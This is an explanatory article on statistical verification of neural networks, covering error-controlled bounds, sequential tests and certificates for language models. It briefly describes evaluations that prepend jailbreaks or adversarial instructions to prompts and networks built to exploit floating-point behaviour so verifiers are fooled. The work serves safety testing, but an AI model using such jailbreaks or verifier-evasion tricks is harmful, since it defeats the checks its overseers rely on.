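# Neural network verification by sampling: claims with controlled error and estimates without it

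## What a probabilistic verification claim says

Neural network verification is the task of establishing that a trained network meets a stated requirement, usually called a *property*, on a stated set of inputs. For an image classifier, the property is most often robustness, which means that the predicted label stays the same when someone alters the pixels slightly. For a network that gives aircraft steering advice, a property might rule out advice that leads to a collision. Such properties can be proved mathematically, but proof scales badly to large networks. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes exact verification as NP-complete, and the exact methods it covers can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many researchers therefore test instead, running the network on randomly drawn inputs and counting how often the property fails.

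Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly, and a tester draws 10,000 independent random perturbations of it within a fixed radius r and finds that none changes the label. The tester can then claim, with 99% confidence, that a random perturbation has less than about a 0.00046 probability of changing the label. If the true probability were higher, at most about 1% of such tests would find no failures. A failure rate of zero in the sample doesn't mean the true rate is zero, since a network that fails on one random perturbation in 100,000 would pass the same test about 90% of the time. The test also doesn't show that no perturbation within r changes the label, because 10,000 points are a tiny part of the region.

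Drawing more samples shrinks the bound but never proves that no violation exists. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) tested 500 properties of a small collision-detection network, of which 172 were known to have violations. They drew ten billion random inputs per property, and for 8 of the 172, none of those inputs violated the property.

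### Verifiers and their verdicts

Webb and colleagues express a property through a function s(x), computed from the network's output on input x. The input violates the property if s(x) ≥ 0. For a classifier, s(x) is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. A *verifier* is a program that takes the network, the property and a region of inputs and returns a verdict. It is *sound* if it returns "verified" only when the region contains no violating input. It is *complete* if it withholds that verdict only when the region contains a violating input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) also requires a complete verifier to produce the violating input.

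An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the network is robust. Such verifiers typically compute a lower bound on the smallest margin between the correct label's score and the other labels' scores anywhere in the region. If the true smallest margin is 0.2 and the computed bound is −0.1, the network is robust but the verifier has not proved it. As Li, Xie and Li point out, "not verified" can therefore mean either that the network is not robust or that the method is too loose to prove that it is.

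If random testing finds a single input that violates a property, the network does not always satisfy that property, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. Finding no violations is much weaker evidence that the property always holds. Testers need probability to interpret runs that find few or no violations.

### The violation probability

Let D be the *input distribution*, the distribution from which the tester draws inputs. The *violation probability* is

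p = Pr[s(x) ≥ 0 for x drawn from D] = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} D(x) dx,

where the indicator 1{·} equals 1 on violating inputs and 0 elsewhere, and D(x) is the density of D. The integral adds up the weight that D places on violations.

A different D gives a different p for the same network. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, defend this dependence. They argue that a failure on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable when nobody is attacking the network, so they require robustness only with high probability over pairs of nearby inputs. They also concede that the real distribution is usually unknown and suggest using a standard one instead. But if a tester samples uniformly from a ball around a photograph, the result applies to uniform noise, not to motion blur or a dirty lens.

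Even p = 0 is a weaker claim than "no violating input exists". For example, a network with a single input x, uniform between 0 and 1, needs only two neurons to compute s(x) = −|x − 0.5|. The property fails only at x = 0.5, and a single point has probability zero under a uniform distribution, so p = 0 although a violation exists. Webb and colleagues equate p = 0 with the classical notion of a formally verifiable network when they define their measure, but in their closing discussion they allow that counterexamples may lie in a set of measure zero.

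Whether p = 0 rules out violations depends on the setting. If the network's outputs vary continuously and D gives weight to every neighbourhood in the region, any input with s(x) strictly above zero is surrounded by other violations, so p is positive. Only exact ties, as in the example, can then be violations when p = 0. If there are finitely many inputs and each has positive probability, p = 0 means that there are no violations at all. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) treats inputs as strings of n bits, so under a uniform distribution p is the number of violating strings divided by 2ⁿ. The larger practical worry is that p is positive but tiny, or that D leaves out part of the region, because an attacker searches for a violating input and has no reason to draw from D.

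### Two probabilities in one claim

A statement such as "p is below 0.00046 with 99% confidence" contains two probabilities. The 0.00046 is an upper bound on how often the network fails on inputs drawn from D. The 99% concerns the random choices made by the *certifier*, the procedure that tests the network and issues the verdict. The confidence is below 100% because an unlucky set of 10,000 draws can miss violations that another set would hit.

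| Symbol | Name | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| θ | threshold | the largest violation probability the user will accept |
| η | margin | the width of the band above θ in which either verdict is allowed |
| δ | failure probability | the chance, over the certifier's own draws, of a wrong claim |

The confidence is 1 − δ. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, put these quantities together in their definition of a sound sampling verifier, which they built as a tool called PROVERO:

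- if p ≤ θ, the certifier returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if p > θ + η, the certifier returns "No" with probability greater than 1 − δ.

Both probabilities are over the certifier's random draws, while p is fixed. A "Yes" supports p ≤ θ + η but not p ≤ θ, because a network with p between θ and θ + η may receive either verdict. In some of the experiments, all three parameters equal 0.01. A "Yes" then means that at most 2% of random inputs violate the property, and the procedure wrongly approves a network with a higher violation rate at most 1% of the time.

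The two layers are easy to confuse because authors use the same words for both. *PROVEN* (2018), a method for certifying networks under random input noise, reports a "confidence level of 99.99%". The certificate has a closed form and the randomness is in the noise, so that figure describes inputs and corresponds to 1 − θ. The introduction to the PROVERO paper uses 1 − δ first for the probability that a network satisfies a property and, a few paragraphs later, for the probability that the verdict is correct. *BaB-prob* (2025), a verifier, separates the layers. It checks whether a classification survives Gaussian noise with probability at least 0.95, so θ is 0.05, and it reports a separate statistical confidence in the final decision, which is above 1 − 10⁻⁴ on nearly all problems.

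Either layer can also occur alone. Li, Xie and Li define probabilistic verification for a worst-case property. If some perturbation within r changes the label, the verifier must return "not verified" with probability at least 1 − δ. This claim has no θ because it covers every perturbation in the region, but the verifier can still be wrong. A claim about p can also have no δ. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network behaves safely by finding safe and unsafe pieces of the input space. The method draws samples, but uses them to decide where to divide the space.

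### What the 99% describes

"99% confidence" describes how reliably the sampling procedure produces a correct bound over repeated runs, not the chance that this particular network's violation probability is below the bound. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, distinguish the random procedure from the fixed interval it has produced. They illustrate this with a deliberately trivial procedure that draws two observations and reports the whole number line as the interval for the mean if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The procedure captures the true mean half the time, so it is a valid 50% procedure, but anyone who sees the reported interval knows whether it contains the mean.

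Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, asked whether the stated probability applies to an interval already computed, and answered "obviously in the negative". He meant confidence as a rule of conduct. Someone who always acts as if the claim were true will, over many uses, be wrong no more often than the stated error rate.

The test can meet its guarantee of erring in at most 1% of runs even if every certificate it issues is false. Suppose each of 1,000 networks has p = 0.0005, just above the bound of 0.00046. The 10,000-draw test passes each one with a probability of about 0.7%, so it issues about seven certificates, all of them false.

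A Bayesian can calculate the probability that a certified network meets the bound only by adding a prior probability, a judgement about how good such networks tend to be before anyone tests them. Suppose 90% of a supplier's networks have p = 0.0005 and the rest never fail. By Bayes' rule, a network with a clean run then has about a 94% chance of being one that never fails. If 99.9% of the supplier's networks have p = 0.0005, the same clean run leaves a chance of only 13%. With a prior that treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the probability that p is below the bound after a clean run is almost exactly 99%, which may be why the misreading seldom looks wrong. But under that prior, a network is as likely to fail on more than half of its inputs as on fewer than half, and few people would believe this of a trained classifier. All these calculations concern one property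 under one distribution, so they don't show that the network is safe in any wider sense.

### Three grades of claim

A *deterministic guarantee* is true whenever the verifier issues it. An *error-controlled claim*, which many authors call probabilistically sound, comes from a procedure proven to give a wrong claim with probability at most δ. An *uncontrolled estimate* is a violation rate or robustness score with no proven bound on its error.

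The grade depends on the claim and its proof, and the same data can support claims of different grades. From the 10,000 clean draws, a tester can report a violation rate of zero, which is an uncontrolled estimate, or report that p is below 0.00046 at 99% confidence, which is an error-controlled claim. The form of a verdict doesn't reveal its grade either. The algorithm that Mangal and colleagues propose first computes a set of inputs large enough to contain every violation. It then samples inside that set to estimate the violation probability, compares the estimate with the tolerance, and returns "true" or "false". This output looks like a verifier's, but the algorithm provides no bound δ on the probability that sampling error put the estimate on the wrong side of the tolerance.

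Deterministic guarantees can also fail, because of floating-point arithmetic. A proof usually treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit features of the environment they run in, such as the order and precision of floating-point operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A deterministic guarantee therefore rules out sampling error but not other sources of error.

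The line between the second and third grades became explicit in 2019. In a paper at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, Webb and colleagues proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of formal verification with an estimate of p, using a sampler designed for rare events. They acknowledged that when the search finds no violation, the method yields only a "statistical estimate of unsatisfiability", where "unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists. They also wrote that the method could conclude statistically that p lies below a tolerance, but they did not give the δ that an error-controlled claim requires.

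Baluta and colleagues replied the same year, arguing that plain random sampling gives sound estimates only when violations are common enough, and that specialised samplers for rare events, including Webb and colleagues', "do not provide soundness guarantees". They required an estimate to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true number of violating inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, and built a counting tool to meet this requirement.

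A relative-error guarantee is demanding because an estimate within any factor of the true count must be zero when that count is zero and positive otherwise. Such an estimate therefore decides, with error probability at most δ, whether any violation exists, so producing it is hard for the same reason formal verification is. Baluta and colleagues show that no sampling scheme can meet this standard in polynomial time for every network unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists consider false. Their tool handled networks of about 50,000 parameters with weights restricted to +1 and −1, whereas Webb and colleagues had run theirs on an ordinary network of about two million parameters.

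The objection was that the estimates lacked a proven error bound, not that they were inaccurate. On the collision-detection benchmark, the rare-event sampler found a counterexample for all 172 violable properties, including the 8 that ten billion plain draws had missed. But a user with a larger network does not know in advance which properties are violable, and without a δ has no stated limit on how often an estimate of zero is wrong. Sampling can still give a guarantee. PROVERO does so by solving an easier problem, deciding whether p is below θ or more than η above it, which does not require telling a very small p from zero.

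## Bounding a violation rate with a fixed number of random tests

A tester can fix the number of draws n in advance, run the network on every draw and count the violations, then use elementary probability to attach an error probability δ to the result. The distribution of the count depends only on n and the violation rate p, so the method works for networks of any size or architecture, and the tester doesn't need to see the weights.

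### When no test fails

A random input from D avoids a violation with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the claim "p is below θ" is false, which means that p is at least θ. A clean run, meaning one without violations, then has a probability of at most (1 − θ)ⁿ. If the tester makes the claim only after a clean run, and chooses n so that

(1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ δ,

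then the probability of a false claim is at most δ. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − θ), which is close to ln(1/δ)/θ when θ is small.

For θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is 4.6052 divided by 0.0010005, or 4,602.9, so the tester needs 4,603 clean tests. Solving the same inequality for θ gives θ = 1 − δ^(1/n), the smallest bound that n clean tests support. With 10,000 clean tests and δ = 0.01, θ is about 0.00046, the bound in the photograph example.

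Under this formula, raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra tests than lowering the threshold. Moving from 99% to 99.99% confidence only doubles the number of tests, to 9,206, whereas lowering θ from 0.001 to 0.0001 multiplies it by ten. Webb and colleagues drew ten billion samples without finding a violation for each of eight properties that can be violated. For any one of these properties, that result would support the claim, at 99% confidence, that p is below 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

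The rule often rejects good networks. A network with p = 0.0001, a tenth of θ = 0.001, produces at least one violation in 4,603 tests more than a third of the time, and the tester can then claim nothing. A bound that allows for some violations avoids this.

### When some tests fail

The standard choice is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. After k violations in n draws, the upper bound p_U is the violation probability at which a count of k or lower would have probability exactly δ:

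Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p_U)ⁿ remains, and the formula reduces to the zero-violation bound.

For 3 violations in 10,000 draws, the 99% upper bound is about 0.0010. A network with that violation probability would produce ten violations on average, and three or fewer only about 1% of the time. The bound is more than three times the observed rate of 0.0003.

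The bound is wrong when p_U falls below the true violation probability p. The sum decreases as the violation probability in it increases, so this happens only if a count of k or lower has probability less than δ under the true p. If m is the largest count with this property, the bound is wrong only when the tester sees m or fewer violations, which has probability less than δ by the definition of m. The argument holds for every p and n and uses no approximation.

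Because violation counts are whole numbers, the bound's actual error rate is usually below δ. In the earlier example with p = 0.0005 and 10,000 draws, the 99% bound is wrong only when the draws contain no violations, which happens about 0.7% of the time.

A tester who also wants a lower bound splits δ equally between the two bounds. Three violations in 10,000 tests then give a 99% interval from about 0.00003 to 0.0011. If no test finds a violation, the lower bound is zero.

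### Choosing the sample size for a stated accuracy

Clopper–Pearson gives a bound once the count is known. A tester who wants to promise a certain accuracy before drawing anything can use *Hoeffding's inequality*. For the observed rate p̂ = k/n, it states that

Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ η] ≤ 2·exp(−2nη²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the sample size n = ln(2/δ)/(2η²). At 99% confidence, estimating p to within 0.01 takes 26,492 draws, and estimating it to within 0.001 takes about 2.65 million. The formula does not contain p, so the tester can use it without a prior estimate of how often the network fails.

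Such an estimate can also settle the verifier PROVERO's threshold test, which allows a margin η above θ. The tester estimates p to within η/2 and answers "Yes" if the estimate is at most θ + η/2. Baluta and colleagues calculated that this would take over 55 million samples for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, or more than 1,083 hours at 70.9 milliseconds per sample. They used this figure to argue for tests that can stop early. Much of the sample count comes from the inequality they applied, a Chernoff bound with looser constants. For any given p, only one of the two answers can be wrong, so a one-sided Hoeffding bound is enough. It requires 2·ln(1/δ)/η² samples, or about 9.2 million, which would take about 180 hours. That is still a lot for one property of one network.

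Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary when violations are rare, because its sample size must suffice for the worst case, p = 0.5, where the observed rate varies most between runs. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) compared two methods in *SAVER*, a toolbox for checking whether a network's outputs stay inside a given set. Both methods had to establish, at 99.9% confidence, that outputs stay inside with probability 0.999. The first used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of a whole estimated distribution and leads to the same sample-size formula as Hoeffding's. With an error of 0.001, it required 3,800,452 samples. The second enlarges or shrinks the set until it just contains every sampled output, and required 12,510 samples.

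The error in the first method was as large as the violation probability the user would accept, so the method could confirm the requirement only if no sample fell outside the set. For a set chosen beforehand, the zero-violation bound supports the same conclusion from 6,905 samples with no violations. The first method uses a larger sample, but it also estimates the whole distribution of distances from the set's edge.

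### What the bounds assume

All three bounds need independent draws from D. Suppose a tester runs 4,603 tests, but the test generator has repeated each of about 460 distinct inputs ten times. If no test finds a violation, the result supports only p < 0.01, instead of the p < 0.001 that 4,603 independent tests would support. Dependence is harder to spot when inputs are similar but not identical, such as consecutive frames of a video.

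The proofs also assume that n is fixed before the first draw. If a tester discards a run after seeing a violation and starts again with new inputs, the probability of a false claim for a network with p = θ rises from 1% to almost 2%. With ten attempts, it reaches about 10%. Stopping early when the results look good also raises this probability, and rules that allow early stopping need their own proofs.

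The zero-violation and Clopper–Pearson bounds require a yes/no result for each test, and the tester must choose the criterion before looking at the data. Hoeffding's inequality also covers scores between 0 and 1, for which it bounds the error of the average score.

### Why a standard error is not error control

Many evaluations report an observed rate with a *standard error*, an estimate of how much the rate would vary between samples. For a violation rate p̂ observed over n tests, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p̂, because the violation count is approximately normal when n is large and violations are plentiful.

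The approximation fails badly when there are few violations. Suppose p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000. The probability of seeing no violation is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. When that happens, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and excludes p. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains p only about 63% of the time. Raising the nominal confidence to 99.99% doesn't help, because it only multiplies the standard error of 0 by a larger number.

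The following table compares one-sided 99% upper bounds on p from 10,000 draws.

| Violations | Normal approximation | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00046 | 0.0152 |
| 3 | 0.00070 | 0.0010 | 0.0155 |
| 100 | 0.0123 | 0.0126 | 0.0252 |

The normal approximation is nearly right with a hundred violations, but understates the bound by about 30% with three. It is therefore least accurate for networks that rarely fail, which are the ones safety evaluators hope to certify. Hoeffding's bound is valid in every row, but when there are no violations it is 33 times larger than the exact bound.

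A standard error can still be useful as a rough indication of spread, but it does not turn an estimate into an error-controlled claim.

### Additive and relative error

Hoeffding's inequality controls *additive error*, the distance between the estimate and p. An additive error of 0.001 is small if p is 0.2, but if p is 0.0001, it allows any estimate from zero to eleven times p. *Relative error* is that distance divided by p, so a relative error of at most 10% means the estimate is between 0.9p and 1.1p, however small p is.

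The relative accuracy of an estimated violation rate depends on how many violations the sample contains. In n independent draws with violation rate p, the number of violations has mean np and, for small p, a standard deviation close to √(np), so the typical relative error is about 1/√(np). Reaching a relative error of 10% requires roughly 100 violations, which takes about 100/p draws.

The Chernoff bound that Baluta and colleagues use makes this rigorous. With relative error ε in place of a fixed distance, it gives a sufficient sample size of

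n = 3·ln(2/δ) / (ε²p).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 1.6 million draws if p = 0.001, and 1.6 billion if p is one in a million. A sharper inequality could reduce the constant but not the factor 1/p. With fewer than 1/p draws, the sample contains no violation at least a third of the time, and the tester then cannot distinguish p from p/10. Even to see at least one violation with 99% probability, the tester needs about 4.6/p draws.

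The formula also contains the unknown p, so a tester who fixes n beforehand can guarantee relative accuracy only for violation probabilities above some assumed minimum. An upper bound such as "p is below 0.001" needs no such assumption, which is one reason certificates usually take that form.

### Binomial certificates for language models

The same bounds apply to language models, because the tester only needs to run the model. But the tester must supply a distribution over prompts and a way to turn each free-text answer into a yes or a no.

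Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, introduced LLMCert-B, a certifier for bias between demographic groups. It starts from a small set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, for example a man in one prompt and a woman in the other. Each trial draws a random prefix, puts it in front of every prompt, and passes the model's answers to an automatic bias detector, which returns one yes/no verdict for the whole set. The prefixes come from one of three distributions: random tokens, mixtures of *jailbreaks* (texts written to defeat a model's safety training), or a jailbreak with noise added to its internal numerical representation. The resulting probability applies to the chosen kind of prefix and could differ greatly from the rate of biased answers in ordinary use.

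The certifier applies Clopper–Pearson to 50 trials at 95% confidence. If all 50 answers are unbiased, the interval for the probability of an unbiased answer runs from 0.93 to 1. A single certificate therefore cannot rule out a bias rate of 7%, even for a model that is never biased, but it can still show that a model fails often. For GPT-4 (2023), the lower and upper bounds under jailbreak mixtures averaged 0.80 and 0.96 over 250 prompt sets, although its answers were unbiased 99.9% of the time when the testers used the main jailbreak unmodified. An earlier version of the work, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), kept drawing prefixes until a bound crossed a threshold. The confidence guarantee of fixed-n Clopper–Pearson intervals does not apply to that procedure.

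*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) builds prompts from *knowledge graphs*, databases that store facts as links between entities. Its certifier, first called QuaCer-C and later LLMCert-C, draws a random piece of the graph, such as a drug linked to one disease it treats and another for which it is dangerous. It turns this piece into a multiple-choice question with a randomly chosen wording and adds background text that contains the answer. In the harder setting, it also shuffles the text and inserts passages about related but irrelevant entities. A string match checks the answer. Each certificate uses 250 prompts at 95% confidence and takes 10 to 20 minutes. On medical questions, the lower and upper bounds on GPT-4o's probability of answering correctly averaged 0.97 and 1.00 without the distracting passages, and 0.85 and 0.95 with them.

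For comparison, the same authors ran an ordinary benchmark of 50 fixed questions for each of nine types of medical question, and reported only the average score. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 1.00, a violation rate of zero. If the model answered all 450 questions correctly, the zero-violation bound puts its average error rate below 1.0% at 99% confidence. But the score may be rounded. Two wrong answers would also give 1.00, and would raise the bound to 1.9%. For a single question type, 50 correct answers out of 50 rule out only error rates above 8.8%.

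These intervals also help explain why the benchmark looked better than the certificates. Most of the gap comes from a change in the prompt distribution, though the paper attributes it to benchmarks inflating performance. The benchmark questions contained no distracting passages. Without such passages, the certificate for Gemini-1.5-Pro had average bounds of 0.97 and 1.00, consistent with the benchmark score. With them, the bounds fell to 0.92 and 0.98. A confidence interval around the benchmark score would not have revealed this gap.

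The 95% in these results applies to each certificate separately. If nine independent intervals each have exactly 95% confidence, the probability that all nine are right is only 63%, and for fifty it is 8%. Clopper–Pearson intervals usually have higher coverage than their nominal level, but ranking many models with a stated overall confidence still requires a smaller δ for each interval. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one claim is wrong is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities.

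*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) applies this accounting to models that predict the next character in a Shakespeare text. It uses Hoeffding's inequality because the measured quantity is a prediction loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Twelve Hoeffding bounds each have a failure probability of 1/480 and two further bounds each have 1/80, for a total of 5%. With 50,000 draws, the Hoeffding margin is 0.00786. A single bound at 95% confidence would have a margin of about 0.0055, so guaranteeing all the claims jointly widens the margin by less than half.

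### Certificates since 2025

Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) formally published the work on knowledge graphs as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) turned the approach into *Lumos*, a programming language for writing prompt distributions. A Lumos program samples parts of a graph, converts them into prompts and passes the judged results to a certifier. It is designed to draw samples independently from a single distribution, so users don't have to enforce this by hand. The judge remains an external program, so the interval bounds how often the judge reports success, whether or not those reports are correct.

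The language can also express an existing certificate for conversations with several turns. The graph links related harmful questions, and a random path through it becomes one conversation. Each conversation counts as a single trial, with a violation if any answer is harmful. Individual answers can't be counted as independent trials because the model's later answers depend on its earlier ones. The *Lumos* paper also lists a certificate for how AI agents select tools, and cites an Amazon technical report on its Nova 2 models as evidence that companies have begun to use statistical certification.

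In one experiment, the Lumos team tested models that take images as input on simulated driving scenes. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B a road that was clear for a right turn and asked whether the turn was possible. The model was right 83.2% of the time in clear weather (95% interval 78% to 88%) and 6.0% of the time in heavy rain (95% interval 3% to 10%). The intervals are too far apart for sampling error to plausibly explain the drop.

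Publishing the interval and the sample size also lets readers check the arithmetic. The stated sample size is 200, but 83.2% of 200 is 166.4, which is not a whole number. A count of 208 out of 250 would match both the percentage and the interval, so the actual sample may have been larger than stated.

The 6% is harder to interpret as a measure of safety, because the correct answer was "yes" in every scene and a model that answered "no" out of caution in the rain was always marked wrong. In one example, the model advised against the turn because visibility was poor. The abstract calls such responses "incorrect and unsafe", but the interval only bounds how often the model is incorrect.

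Testing one answer per prompt leaves out the other answers the model might have given. *BEAVER* (2025) computes deterministic lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a property. A tester can then sample prompts and apply a statistical bound to the results. A prompt counts as risky when its verified bounds meet a preset criterion, so the randomness in the guarantee comes only from the choice of prompts. For a distribution of requests for private information, each preceded by adversarial instructions, at least 42% of prompts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. With 300 samples, raising the confidence to 99% lowered the bounds on the share of risky prompts by only one to two percentage points.

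The Lumos team averaged the same per-prompt bounds over 50 prompts instead of sorting prompts into risky and safe. Because the averaged values lie between 0 and 1, they used the *empirical Bernstein bound*, which gives a narrower margin when the values vary little. They applied it separately to the lower and upper bounds, with half of δ for each. For Qwen-3 4B, the average interval for the probability of keeping an email address private ran from 0.52 to 0.76, which implies at least a 24% chance of a leak. Part of the width comes from the small sample. With 50 prompts and a failure probability of 0.025 on each side, the margin includes a fixed term of about 0.21 even if all the values are identical.

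A tester can also hold the prompt constant and sample only the model's answers, since most language models choose their words partly at random. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses such samples to compute 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of a harmful answer. This probability depends on the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, so an interval computed at one temperature doesn't apply to another.

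Well-trained models rarely give harmful answers, so a random sample often contains none. After 1,000 harmless answers, the 99% interval runs from 0 to about 0.53%, whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Extrapolating from less extreme outputs could give a more specific estimate, but its error would have no proven bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* instead steers the model towards harmful outputs as it generates text, which gives a rigorous lower bound above zero.

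## Threshold tests that stop early

A tester who fixes the number of draws in advance does the same work on every network. Suppose the user will accept a violation rate of 10% and the network fails on 30% of inputs. A few dozen draws are enough to show that the network exceeds the limit, but estimating p precisely enough for a narrow margin takes millions. *Sequential tests* stop once the evidence is strong enough. They need their own proofs because stopping based on the results changes the probability of a wrong claim.

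### What a decision costs

The cost of deciding whether p is below θ depends on how far apart the two are. The relevant measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a paper on controlling the risk of language-model outputs, gives a lower limit of D(1 − δ‖δ)/D(p‖θ) on the average number of draws for any sequential test that errs with probability at most δ in either direction. For p = 0.3, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 29 draws.

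If the network never fails and θ = 0.001, the limit is about 4,500 draws, close to the 4,603 clean tests that the zero-violation rule requires. Near the threshold, halving the distance between p and θ roughly quadruples the number of draws needed, and at p = θ no number is enough. The margin η keeps the number finite by allowing either answer when p is in a narrow band near θ.

### How repeated checks break the guarantee

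Suppose a tester computes the 99% Clopper–Pearson upper bound after every draw and stops as soon as the bound falls to 0.001. The tester would stop after 4,603 draws with no violations, about 6,640 with one, about 8,400 with two, and so on. If p is exactly 0.001, each of these checks alone has a 1% chance of passing the network. But a network that fails the first check can still pass a later one, so the chance of a false pass rises to 1.6% by the second check, 2.0% by the third and 3.0% by the sixth, at about 13,100 draws. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that a tester who never gave up would eventually pass the network with certainty.

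Repeated checking is common. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which deals with experiments on the inner workings of networks, describes evaluators who look at the results after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions and decide whether to continue. *AdaStop* (2026), a method for deciding when to stop labelling test inputs, includes a rule that stops once the upper end of a Wilson interval falls below a threshold. The rule may save labelling effort, but because the Wilson interval is approximate and assumes a fixed sample size, its nominal confidence does not limit how often the rule stops wrongly.

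### Splitting δ over planned checks

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of checks, K, beforehand and run each with failure probability δ/K. By the union bound, the chance that any check gives a wrong answer is at most δ, even though the checks share data. With ten checks and δ = 0.01, each has a failure probability of 0.001, and a clean run must reach 6,905 draws instead of 4,603 before the tester can claim p < 0.001.

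The shares can also shrink over time, so that the number of checks needs no limit. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives the check after draw n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ over all n, so the Hoeffding bounds computed from them hold at every sample size at once with probability at least 1 − δ. After 10,000 draws at δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.035, wider than the 0.016 for a sample size fixed in advance.

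### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published a more economical test in 1945. It compares two specific values of the violation probability, here θ and θ + η. After n draws with k violations, the tester computes how much more probable the results are under the higher value:

Λ = ((θ + η)/θ)ᵏ · ((1 − θ − η)/(1 − θ))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The tester returns "No" once Λ reaches 1/δ, returns "Yes" once it falls to δ, and otherwise draws another sample. With θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, each violation doubles Λ and each clean draw lowers it by about 0.1%. A run without violations ends in "Yes" after 4,599 draws, and each violation adds about 690 draws. The tester returns "No" if seven violations occur within the first 246 draws.

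The proof uses *Ville's inequality*. If a quantity is never negative, starts at 1 and has an expected value that never rises, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The next draw leaves the expected value of Λ unchanged when p = θ and lowers it when p < θ. The chance of a false "No" at any point in the run is therefore at most δ. The same argument applied to 1/Λ limits false "Yes" answers when p is at least θ + η.

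*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, calculates that Wald's test needs roughly 58 sessions to distinguish a rate of 0.95 from 0.85 at a 5% error level. A Hoeffding estimate accurate to within 0.1 needs 184 sessions. The tester may stop only when Λ reaches one of its two limits. The paper warns that the test does not protect a team that watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good.

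### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* lets the tester stop at any time and for any reason. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … such that

Pr[p lies in Cₙ for every n] ≥ 1 − δ.

For ordinary confidence intervals, "for every n" stands outside the probability. Each interval has at most a δ chance of missing p, but the chance that at least one misses it can be much larger. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the position of "for every n" as the key difference.

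Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed a general theory that extends Wald's test to many kinds of data. For yes/no results, one construction compares each candidate value q with a weighted average of all the alternatives:

Mₙ(q) = ∫ rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ w(r) dr / (qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ),

where w is a fixed weighting over possible violation rates r. The interval Cₙ contains every q for which Mₙ(q) is still below 1/δ. If q is the true violation probability, Mₙ(q) has expected value 1 at every step, and Ville's inequality gives the guarantee.

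Continuous checking roughly doubles the number of draws needed when no violation occurs. With δ = 0.01 and a common choice of w, the Beta(½, ½) distribution, the upper end of the interval falls to 0.001 after about 9,770 draws without a violation, compared with 4,603 for a single planned check. In return, the tester can continue after a violation without having planned for it.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) bases its stopping rule on this idea. The method samples a model's answers to one prompt until the interval for the violation rate lies entirely above or below the permitted rate.

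### How PROVERO works

PROVERO, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, runs a series of fixed-size tests, starting with ones that use few samples and can settle only easy cases. Its answer must be right with probability at least 1 − δ unless p lies between θ and θ + η.

The building block is a tester that distinguishes p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂. It draws N inputs and compares the observed rate p̂ with a cut-off t between θ₁ and θ₂, answering "Yes" at or below t and "No" above it. Write η₁ for the distance from θ₁ up to t, and η₂ for the distance from t up to θ₂. The paper's Chernoff bounds put the probability of a false "No" at most at exp(−Nη₁²/(3θ₁)) and that of a false "Yes" at most at exp(−Nη₂²/(2θ₂)). Setting both equal to δ and requiring η₁ + η₂ = θ₂ − θ₁ gives

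N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² · ln(1/δ) / (θ₂ − θ₁)².

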